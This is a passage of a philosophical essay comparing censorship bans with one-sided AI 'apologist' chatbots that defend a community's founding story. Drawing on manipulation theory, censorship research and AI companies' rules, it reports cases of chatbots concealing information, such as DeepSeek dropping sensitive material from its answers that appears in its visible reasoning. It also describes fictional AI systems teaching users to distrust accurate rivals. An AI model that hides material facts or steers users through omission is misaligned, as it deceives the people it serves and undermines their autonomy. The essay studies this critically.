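An open ban can also come with threats. The elders might expel anyone who gets round the filter, and a government might imprison them. Someone who ignores the apologist at worst gets another polite answer. The philosopher Joel Feinberg arranged methods of influence on a scale of force, from compulsion to simple requests, and put manipulation near persuasion. On that scale, the ban is worse. Hannah's ability to resent the filter is some consolation, but it doesn't make the filter respectful, just as prisoners' ability to resent their guards doesn't make prison respectful.

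A ban also applies to people who disagree with it, including those with the best reasons to. The filter blocks the letters for Hannah, her most devout neighbour and a retired teacher who has studied the founding for forty years. The apologist affects only those who consult it, and the teacher can still find the letters. If the elders are wrong about the founder, he may notice and tell others. The ban removes one of the community's main ways of discovering such a mistake, which makes it harder to correct.

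The philosopher Sarah Buss denies the main premise of the opposing argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulation doesn't deprive people of the ability to choose, and usually depends on their making their own choices. She also thinks a sensible person wouldn't object to every kind of manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. If Buss is right, the apologist may treat Hannah badly, but it hasn't taken away her autonomy, whereas a ban does take away an option.

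The obvious reply is that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve what they have chosen to pursue. If Hannah stays because she wants to live in a community with an honest founder, but he wasn't honest, she has made her own choice without getting what she wanted. Massimo Renzo goes further, arguing that manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons for their own ends, rather than bypassing it, and that this makes manipulation a special way of using someone. He thinks this is true even when the manipulator wants the other person to be happy. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) describes a similar worry about nudges that are compatible with good reasoning. The worry is that their designers can rely on people to guide themselves toward the designers' goals, which exploits one part of autonomy to undermine others.

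This is a good description of the apologist at its most effective. Hannah reads the letters, compares them with what the apologist tells her, reasons carefully and decides to stay. She makes that decision herself, but the elders arranged what she would reason about so that careful reasoning would lead her to stay. The ban can't use her reasoning to keep her in this way, but that hardly counts in its favour if she also faces expulsion for reading the letters.

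### If the wrong lies in violating rights

The argument from Raz's contrast assumes that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to someone's reasoning. Gibert (2023) rejects this in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*. She argues that when manipulating people is wrong, it is wrong not because it stops them from acting autonomously, but because it infringes some other right they have against interference. Such rights are sometimes called autonomy rights, but on her view they aren't rights to be able to act autonomously.

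Gibert draws much of her support from cases in which people make someone else's reasoning worse but seem to do nothing wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, hoping he will try something reckless. A police negotiator exploits a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender. Gibert thinks that if bad effects on reasoning were enough to make an influence wrong, these people would at least owe an apology.

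Her view makes the ban easier to condemn. Hannah is an adult, the archive is willing to show her the letters, and the elders are blocking her access. If people have any rights against interference, these plausibly include a right to receive what a willing speaker offers. Hannah might have waived that right by agreeing to the filter, but growing up in a community doesn't amount to agreeing to its rules.

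The apologist is harder to classify. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024), a reply to Gibert, quotes her formula, which doesn't count giving people additional reasons as wrongful manipulation. So the apologist can't wrongfully manipulate Hannah merely by telling her about the forgiven rent. The complaint has to be that the apologist didn't mention the farm, and it isn't obvious that Hannah has a right to hear about every land sale that might interest her. A stranger who knew about the farm could presumably keep quiet without wronging her.

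However, Gibert thinks people have a right not to be misled, even by true statements. In one case, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that he has no chance. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. An apologist that poses as a neutral adviser seems to violate Hannah's right too, because it lets her mistake a selection for the whole story. A clearly labelled apologist probably doesn't, or at least not to the same extent. So on Gibert's view, the blocked letters would wrong Hannah more clearly than the labelled apologist would. The disguised apologist and the ban would each violate a different right.

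Parmer isn't persuaded, pointing out that Gibert has no general theory of rights against interference, so the right not to be misled looks like something she added to deal with an awkward case. He also finds it strange that there could be a right not to be misled but none against being manipulated, since the two wrongs are so similar. His objections matter because the verdict on the apologist depends almost entirely on which rights one adds to the list. For example, a right not to have one's confidences used for persuasion would count against tailoring, and Gibert's formula doesn't determine whether Hannah has that right.

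Parmer also notes that Gibert takes her examples from sport, sales and courtrooms, where people already argue about which tactics are acceptable and conventions help to excuse the acceptable ones. A basketball player expects his opponent to taunt him, but Hannah has no comparable warning unless somebody has told her what kind of conversation she is having.

### How much people notice censorship

People can resist a ban only if they notice it and care enough to act. Research on China, which runs the largest system of internet censorship, suggests that both conditions often fail. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts divides censorship into fear (threatening people who read or spread forbidden material), friction (making the material slower or more troublesome to reach) and flooding (publishing so much other material that people are distracted from it). Roberts argues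 that the Chinese government relies mostly on friction and flooding for ordinary users, because open threats can draw attention to what it wants to hide.

Only fear fits the case of the seat-belted driver. Someone affected by friction may blame a bad connection or just click on something else. Flooding adds material rather than banning it, so it is more like an apologist that talks constantly without being asked. A real censor can therefore both ban and answer, and has good reasons to make either hard to notice.

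A sudden ban can backfire, as the argument from Raz's contrast would suggest. William Hobbs and Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), studied what happened when China blocked Instagram in 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Users knew exactly what they had lost because they had been using it the day before. Millions got virtual private networks to get their photographs back, but the software also let them reach everything else that was blocked. Users who had shown no interest in politics joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked Wikipedia pages about politics and followed Chinese activists.

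Long-standing bans seem to work differently. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and tracked them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Access alone therefore had little effect on what students knew about politics. The researchers also temporarily encouraged some of these students to read foreign news. Those students kept reading it after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge, beliefs and political attitudes changed substantially.

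These students weren't all deceived, since the firewall is no secret in China. Many apparently knew about the ban in general and didn't feel they were missing much. One likely explanation is that people can't easily tell what something is worth to them if they have never read it. If so, a long enough ban can change what people want to know as well as what they can read. It would then affect how people form their preferences, which Raz thought was distinctive of manipulation.

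Hannah is more like the Instagram users, because she has just come across the catalogue entry and knows that the letters exist and mention rent. If the elders had hidden the whole catalogue since before she was born, she might have been as uninterested in the archive as most of the students were in foreign news. An open ban is easiest to resist when it's new and covers something people already want.

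### Chatbots that refuse and chatbots that recite

A chatbot can censor a subject or answer one-sidedly, and it can switch between the two from one sentence to the next. If it declines to discuss a subject, the user at least learns that the subject is off limits, whereas if it gives an official account, she may not realise that anything is missing. A refusal counts as censorship in this comparison only if it is meant to protect a belief. Google had its Gemini chatbot decline questions about elections in 2024, but its stated reason was caution about errors.

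Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), asked models from China and elsewhere questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused far more often, and when they answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. A user can see a refusal, but she can't tell that an answer is shorter than another model's unless she asks both.

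An audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek comes closer to the case of the missing farm. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara gave the model 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its written reasoning with its final answers. The model often included sensitive material in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer or reworded it. The researchers could see this only because DeepSeek displays its reasoning. If the company had hidden the reasoning, or had kept the facts out of the model's training, the suppression would have been much harder to detect from the same answers.

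Neither study measured how users reacted, so they don't show that people resent refusals more or are misled more by official answers. But they do show that one product combined the methods, and that only the concealed parts took an audit to find.

### Concealment compared with method

Hannah's regimes don't cover every combination of method and concealment, because regime A is an open ban and regime B doesn't specify how much she knows about the apologist. The table therefore separates the method from the concealment. It also refers back to the simple example with twenty documents, in which the full evidence supports the official account with a probability of 16.5%. The table omits regime C because the even-handed adviser neither blocks anything nor defends a fixed conclusion.

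| | Hannah knows | Hannah doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban** | Regime A. She can't read the letters, but she knows what to ask for and whom to blame. If she sees a notice on each of the twelve unfavourable documents and knows why they are blocked: 16.5% | The filter returns an empty page. She thinks there is nothing to read. If the favourable eight still circulate: 96% |
| **Advocacy** | Regime B with a clear label. She can read the letters and expects omissions. If she also knows that there are twenty documents and that she has seen every favourable one: 16.5% | Regime B, posing as a neutral adviser. She can read the letters and takes the answers for the whole case: 96% |

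In this example, what Hannah believes depends only on whether the influence is concealed, not on whether it is a ban or a one-sided answer. The example overstates how much openness helps, because real people rarely know how many documents exist, and experiments on disclosure suggest that they only partly discount what a one-sided chatbot says, even after reading its instructions.

Concealment also seems to explain much of the complaint she would make later. Suppose she learns at thirty that the community had hidden things from her for ten years. It probably wouldn't matter much to her whether a filter had removed documents from her searches or a chatbot had left them out of its answers. Either way, she would feel that people she trusted had made a fool of her. If she had known about a ban all along, she might have been angry for ten years, but she could have argued, appealed or left.

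But the open cells aren't equally open, because the apologist's label is much less specific than the notice of a ban. A labelled apologist therefore belongs somewhere between the open and hidden columns, and some of banning's apparent advantage over answering comes from its more specific notice.

The method matters more as the penalties grow. If Hannah would lose her home for reading the letters, the open ban is worse than the disguised apologist, however honest the notice is. The method also matters to everyone else in the valley, because the apologist leaves the letters available to people who might correct the account. When the ban is mild and easy to get around, like a filter on one website, these differences are smaller and concealment probably accounts for more of the wrong.

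Concealment and method together don't explain all of the wrong. In all four cells, the elders have decided that it is better for Hannah not to weigh certain facts herself. Telling her so is more honest than hiding it, but she could reasonably object to the decision as well as to the secrecy.

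## Conditions under which one-sided answering could respect autonomy

Hannah can object that the elders decided for her which facts she should weigh. Her objection would be much weaker if she had made that decision herself, or could easily undo it. One-sided answering might respect her autonomy if she chose the apologist knowing its aim, if she knew enough about its slant to weigh its answers properly, if it gave her contrary evidence when she asked, or if she could still reach advisers who disagreed with it.

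### Choosing the apologist

Hannah's neighbour Ruth is sixty-eight. She read the founder's critics in her thirties, worried about them for two years, and concluded that the official account was true enough to live by. Now she wants a chatbot that will strengthen her faith without going over those criticisms again. The community offers one and tells her plainly what it's for, and she signs up.

It's hard to see how the apologist's omissions wrong Ruth. Breakey says that a listener who expects omissions can decide whether the conversation is still worth having and can look elsewhere for what it leaves out. He doesn't think the US drug regulator's insistence on randomised trials, one of Ahlstrom-Vij's examples of epistemic paternalism, is paternalistic, because the researchers who run the trials know the rules and volunteer for the work.

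But suppose Hannah's community installs the apologist on every child's phone under the name Valley Help, and she has used it since she was eleven for homework and bus times. At eighteen she tapped "accept" on terms that mentioned the app's aim. She has formally consented, but she never chose an apologist over anything else.

A harder case is an adult who picks a faith-affirming chatbot because she expects the alternative to change her mind. In the comments under his post, Shlegeris wrote that if people knew one chatbot would make them lose their religion and another wouldn't, they would quite likely prefer the one that wouldn't, and someone would probably sell it to them. Suppose Hannah's friend Miriam, who has never read the critics, makes that choice.

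Whether her choice is reasonable depends on why she expects to lose her faith. She may think a good enough chatbot could talk her out of any belief, true or false. The conspiracy experiments give her some reason to think so, since a chatbot that was free to lie promoted the theories about as effectively as it debunked them. In that case, her prediction isn't evidence against her faith, and she avoids the chatbot for the same reason she might avoid a hypnotist.

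But she may expect an honest chatbot to change her mind by showing her the documents and reasoning fairly about them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people's confidence now should match what they expect it to be later, which is sensible as long as they expect to reason well and forget nothing. If Miriam is sure that a fair look at the evidence would leave her 30% confident, she should be about 30% confident now, whether or not she looks.

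Miriam may still be entitled not to look. Many people with a parent who had Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, decline the test for whether they will get it too, and doctors respect their decision. But someone who declines the test stays uncertain and knows it, while Miriam's chatbot makes her more confident. She is more like a patient who declines the test and then asks a friend to phone every week with news of a healthy relative. The patient exercises her autonomy in asking for the calls, but if they gradually convince her that she is healthy, she no longer realizes that she doesn't know whether she will get the disease.

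### Tying oneself to the mast

Miriam might go further and tell the chatbot never to give her contrary evidence, even if she begs for it later. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus similarly has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People can use their autonomy to restrict themselves, but it isn't clear that an earlier choice should always override a later one.

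OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, has included an example of this since its October 2026 update. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should ask whether she wants to make an exception, and order the cake if she says yes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that later instructions override earlier ones of equal authority. He objects that people should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this, at least by making the override a real nuisance.

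Someone who makes a rule about cake already knows what cake is like, and nothing she learns at ten in the evening is likely to show that the rule was a mistake. A rule about evidence is different because the person who made it may know more later. Once Miriam has read the tenants' letters, she has a reason to ask about land sales that she didn't have when she told the chatbot never to discuss them.

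Odysseus also had better grounds for his precaution. The goddess Circe had told him that the song lured sailors to their deaths, so he didn't have to judge it by whether it would persuade him. The ropes restrained him but let him hear the song, while wax kept his crew from hearing it. An apologist that keeps Miriam from learning about the farm works like the wax. If she is afraid of leaving the valley in a panic, she could use something more like the ropes, such as promising her sister to wait three months after any upsetting discovery before making a decision.

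Consent to one-sided answers should therefore be renewable, as it is for the man who joins a monastery with restricted reading. Catholic law requires at least a year as a novice and normally at least three years under temporary vows before he can bind himself for life, so he has several chances to leave once he knows what the monastery is like. Miriam's chatbot could ask her every year whether she wants to continue, and tell her roughly how many subjects it has avoided. But her renewal won't mean much if everything she has learned about the founding since the last one came from the apologist, because after ten years she would probably renew gladly whether or not the official account was true.

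### Disclosure that she can use

Even an accurate label is useless if Hannah reads it once and then treats every answer as the whole story. Disclosure would be more useful if it came with each answer. When she asked about the deeds, the apologist could tell her that it was making the case for the founder, that it had started with the bad harvests because she once talked about her grandmother, and that the archive held three documents a critic would cite.

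The Model Spec contains a requirement similar to the part about Hannah's grandmother. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows those assumptions and lets the person correct them. Hannah could likewise tell the apologist to leave her grandmother out of the answer.

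The part about the three documents matters more for her beliefs. People in the disclosure experiments discounted what a chatbot told them once they had read its instructions. But Hannah can't tell from a general label how much to discount, so she may still trust the apologist too much, or may reject everything it says, including a good point about the bank. A community could test its label by giving one group of volunteers the labelled apologist and another group the whole archive. If the apologist's group ended up much more confident in the official account, they would have known about the slant but been unable to correct for it.

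A defender might find this too strict, since nobody expects a party newspaper to list the stories it left out. But a newspaper prints the same stories for all its readers, and its rivals can read it and point out what is missing. Only Hannah sees the answers the apologist gives her, unless she shows them to someone.

### Contrary evidence on request

Suppose Hannah's apologist is at least as forthcoming as LDSBot was when KUER's reporter pressed it about church money. She asks what a critic would say about its answer on the deeds, and it tells her about the farm. By asking one extra question, she has learned what the even-handed adviser would have told her.

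A less forthcoming apologist might confirm the sale only if she asked about that particular farm, which she has never heard of. To meet the condition, an apologist has to answer general questions, such as what it has left out, as well as questions that already name the omitted fact.

American courts have faced the same problem with prosecutors, who are also advocates. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not withhold important evidence that favours the accused when the defence has requested it. In *United States v. Agurs* (1976), the Court extended the duty to some evidence that nobody had requested, since the defence may not know what to ask for. A prosecutor can still argue as hard as she likes for a conviction. Similarly, an apologist could argue only for the founder and still volunteer a fact as important as the sale of the farm.

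Hannah also has to feel safe asking. The plan in Shlegeris's scenario included monitoring systems, and few young people would ask for the critics' case if doing so alerted the elders. Even in private, most people won't ask what is wrong with an answer that satisfies them, and a good apologist gives satisfying answers. So the condition protects people who are already suspicious much better than people who aren't.

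### Rivals within reach

Suppose Hannah never thinks to ask, but one evening she borrows her cousin's phone and puts the same question to a different chatbot, which mentions the farm. Access to rival sources is an especially valuable protection because it works even if the apologist isn't forthcoming. That protection fails if the elders would expel her for borrowing the phone.

Readers of Shlegeris's post argued about whether people in closed communities would still have evenings like this. One commenter speculated that nobody would sell a chatbot that stopped its users from ever talking to an honest one, so most people would meet an honest chatbot sooner or later, through curiosity or by accident. If it cared about them and thought they were in a bad situation, it would eventually talk them out of their beliefs, perhaps by persuading them to keep talking to it. The commenter wasn't very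 confident, and thought a lot depended on how thoroughly a community could prevent such contact without breaking the law.

Shlegeris replied that he saw no structural difference between an honest chatbot and a dishonest one trying to take people's possessions. People will reasonably want an AI system to watch over their own and their children's conversations with other chatbots, and a system that can block swindlers can also block honest critics. Other readers expected AI companies' rules, or governments, to prevent such isolation. Shlegeris agreed that society might mandate policies on how people should reflect and update their beliefs, but said this seemed "illiberal". He compared his scenario to America's acceptance of homeschooling.

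He seems right that forcing everyone to spend time with an even-handed chatbot would be illiberal. But a much weaker rule would keep rival advisers available. The law could forbid communities to stop or punish adults who want to consult another adviser, without requiring anyone to do so. Miriam could keep talking to her apologist for the rest of her life. This rule wouldn't help people who never feel like looking, as most of the Beijing students with free access to foreign news didn't, but it wouldn't impose a standard of reflection on them either.

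Access may also fail to help people who have it. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) is speculative fiction that begins in 2028. Trump's supporters, the far left and people in the middle each use an AI system that shares their worldview. The most accurate system is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and hardly anyone cares that it does best in evaluations. The system for Trump's supporters has found very effective ways to make them distrust the most accurate one.

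In the story, people give their systems money to bet against each other. This ought to show which system to trust, and the accurate system's followers make money at first. But soon all the systems agree about precise, near-term facts, and the less accurate ones develop worldviews that are very hard to test or in which the bets don't matter. They then compete for people who haven't committed to a system, who are easier to convert, until most people with money or influence are firmly committed.

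The story isn't evidence, and Gooen leaves open how much of a persuasive advantage honest systems will have. The experiment in which chatbots had to stick to accurate claims suggests that they will have some. But the story shows how rivals can be available and still have no influence. Its users could open the accurate system whenever they liked, but they have learned to discount it in advance, as people do in an echo chamber. Hannah's question would suit a system that encouraged this, because nobody can settle a bet about whether the founder was generous, though they could settle one about what the bank's records contain. For rivals to be usefully within reach, the apologist must also avoid teaching her to dismiss them unheard, but it can still criticise their answers.

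### An apologist behind a filter

If the elders use only the filter, Hannah sees an unexplained notice and becomes suspicious. If they use only the apologist, she may hear about the farm from her cousin. If they use both, the apologist can explain the notice and the filter can block the cousin's chatbot. The elders then also lose their practical reason to be candid about the farm, because critics are now unlikely to reach her.

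In the example of the twenty documents, an explanation can greatly change what Hannah infers from the ban. Notices on the twelve unfavourable documents would lower her confidence to 16.5%, as long as she knew why the elders had blocked them. The apologist might then tell her, truthfully, that some of the blocked documents contain gossip about living people. If she concludes that the notices have nothing to do with the founder, her confidence returns to 96%, because she no longer learns anything from the ban even though she can still see it.

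The apologist can also help the filter, because people tell a friendly chatbot what is bothering them before they look for documents. If the elders can read those conversations, they can block the land records on the day Hannah first wonders about them.

Combining a filter with one-sided answers is not always objectionable. In a world full of manipulative AI systems, an adult might sensibly use a fraud filter together with a chatbot that answers from the standpoint of her faith. It matters whether the filter blocks material for being fraudulent or for its conclusions, and whether she can switch it off. But Breakey warns that a system for suppressing falsehoods may slip into secretly suppressing truths that might mislead people, and then truths that are politically inconvenient. He thinks Twitter arguably did this during the Covid pandemic. On his reading of the company's internal emails,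 it suppressed accurate concerns about vaccines at the urging of US government agencies.

### Children

Hannah's brother Daniel is nine. His parents chose his apologist, he wouldn't understand a disclosure about its slant, and he doesn't know there are rivals to look for. We can't use conditions that depend on what an adult knows and chooses to decide how to treat him.

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that children hold some rights "in trust", meaning adult rights that a child can't use yet but that other people can violate in advance. For example, someone who cripples a baby violates the right it will later have to walk down the street. On this view, Daniel's parents may teach him their faith, but they may not raise him so that, as an adult, he can't seriously consider any other life. An apologist that answers all his questions until he is eighteen and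 rebuts every objection might do that. It could do so more thoroughly than parents in the past, who couldn't supervise their children's contact with neighbours, libraries and teachers all day.

Parents and communities have an equally serious case. Every upbringing closes some options. A child who never prays will probably find faith hard to acquire at thirty, yet few people accuse secular parents of violating his rights. The philosopher Claudia Mills has argued that a fully open future is neither possible nor desirable, because children have to live some particular life to learn what a life can offer. Some ways of living also exist only because communities raise children in them, so preventing this would leave later generations with fewer options. Somebody has to decide what Daniel learns first, and his parents love him and know him better than any official does. The International Covenant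 on Civil and Political Rights commits states to respect parents' liberty to have their children educated in line with their own convictions. And if AI makes the outside world more manipulative, parents have more reason to protect their children.

The US Supreme Court weighed these claims in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) and allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, earlier than state law permitted. Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that nobody had asked most of the children for their views, and that one of them might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. Both sides can agree that parents' authority fades as a child grows up, but they disagree about when Daniel should hear the critics. Someone persuaded by Feinberg would want him to hear them while he could still easily take up another life. His parents might want him to know the faith well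 enough first to understand what he would be giving up.

A teacher who leaves out true facts because a class would draw the wrong conclusion from them may meet all five of Breakey's conditions for rational manipulation. But Breakey thinks this usually isn't wrong, and suggests calling it "rational curation". He argues that children have a much weaker claim than adults to have their autonomy respected, and that teaching should develop their ability to judge for themselves in the long run. Many pupils also accept that the teacher understands things they don't yet, and so more or less agree to be guided. Breakey admits that this consent is murky, and that some pupils will grow up to resent what their teachers left out.

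He draws the point about the long run from David Godden, who distinguishes a person's epistemic situation, roughly how good her beliefs are, from her epistemic agency, her ability to form good beliefs herself. A paternalist can improve one while damaging the other. Godden therefore suggests that epistemic paternalism is justified only if it rationally empowers the person enough that she can later understand and endorse the interference. A history teacher who tells Daniel a simple story about the founding, then gives Daniel's class the tenants' letters when he is sixteen, could easily meet this condition, because Daniel could then see what the teacher had left out and why.

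The requirement to empower Daniel is essential because an apologist can get his endorsement without empowering him. If it raises him to think that doubters are fools, he may be grateful at twenty that it shielded him from them. To tell whether he really endorses its methods, someone would have to show him what it left out, let him hear from people who disagree, and then ask him. Hannah could take the same test at thirty. Breakey doubts that one-off manipulation of adults would often pass this test. It's also hard to see how leaving out the farm would have taught Hannah to reason better about it.

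### Whether existing rules would allow Hannah's apologist

The elders would probably build their apologist on another company's model, so that company's rules would apply. Human agency is one of the five main values in OpenAI's current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. But the spec also lets developers direct their own applications within OpenAI's boundaries. Infobae reports that users and developers may explicitly ask the model to adopt a particular perspective, but that the model mustn't infer such a wish just from a guess about what a person wants to hear.

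In one of the Spec's examples, a user who has called herself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give her both sides unless she has asked for a partisan view. So ChatGPT shouldn't slant an answer just because Hannah is devout. The elders could openly commission a defender of the official account, but they couldn't pass it off as neutral. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, on the February 2025 version, reports that developers may not present a model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, and that the model may not steer users through selective emphasis or omission.

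It's less clear whether an openly labelled apologist could leave out the farm. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models not to mislead users by default, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It also ruled out using them for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and thezvi found these outer limits unchanged in the new Spec. However, a commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that leaders who wrote a chatbot's instructions could still keep their members from getting information incompatible with the group's ideology. The commenter wasn't sure that this was bad, since it would be odd for a private company to decide which beliefs people may protect. OpenAI shares some of this worry, and warns in the new Spec that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, or what society should choose, risks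 "paternalism or worse".

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter about omissions. It counts false impressions created by true statements or selective framing as deception. It also forbids manipulation that bypasses people's rational agency, and suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, which is close to Breakey's sunlight test. Businesses that build on Claude may give it a persona and restrict its subjects, but may not turn it against its users. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Arguing one side isn't dishonest when it's clear that this is the exercise, so an openly labelled apologist might be acceptable. But if Hannah sincerely asked whether she had heard the whole story, Claude would have to mention the farm or tell her there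 were things it couldn't discuss, which would send her to the archive.

EU law requires more to justify intervening. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if a system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect, so the article could cover an apologist that learned to omit the farm without being told to. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people able to judge accurate information for themselves.

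The ban probably wouldn't cover Hannah's apologist even if it posed as a neutral adviser, because it's hard to call staying in the valley where she grew up a significant harm. The ban would more plausibly apply if the apologist's answers led her to sign her inheritance over to the elders. The article protects people from harmful decisions, and losing the chance to judge the founder for herself isn't obviously a harm it covers.

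| Rules | Openly labelled, and Hannah chose it | Labelled, but hides the farm when she asks for the whole story | Poses as a neutral adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Probably allowed | Unclear; depends on how far developers can override the default against misleading users | Not allowed |
| Anthropic's constitution | Probably allowed as open advocacy | Not allowed | Not allowed |
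| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Allowed | Allowed unless it causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Allowed unless it causes or is likely to cause significant harm |

The companies' documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may not behave that way. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec. The elders could also avoid both companies by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify. Article 5(1)(a) would still apply to them in the EU, but elsewhere they might have only their own rules to follow.
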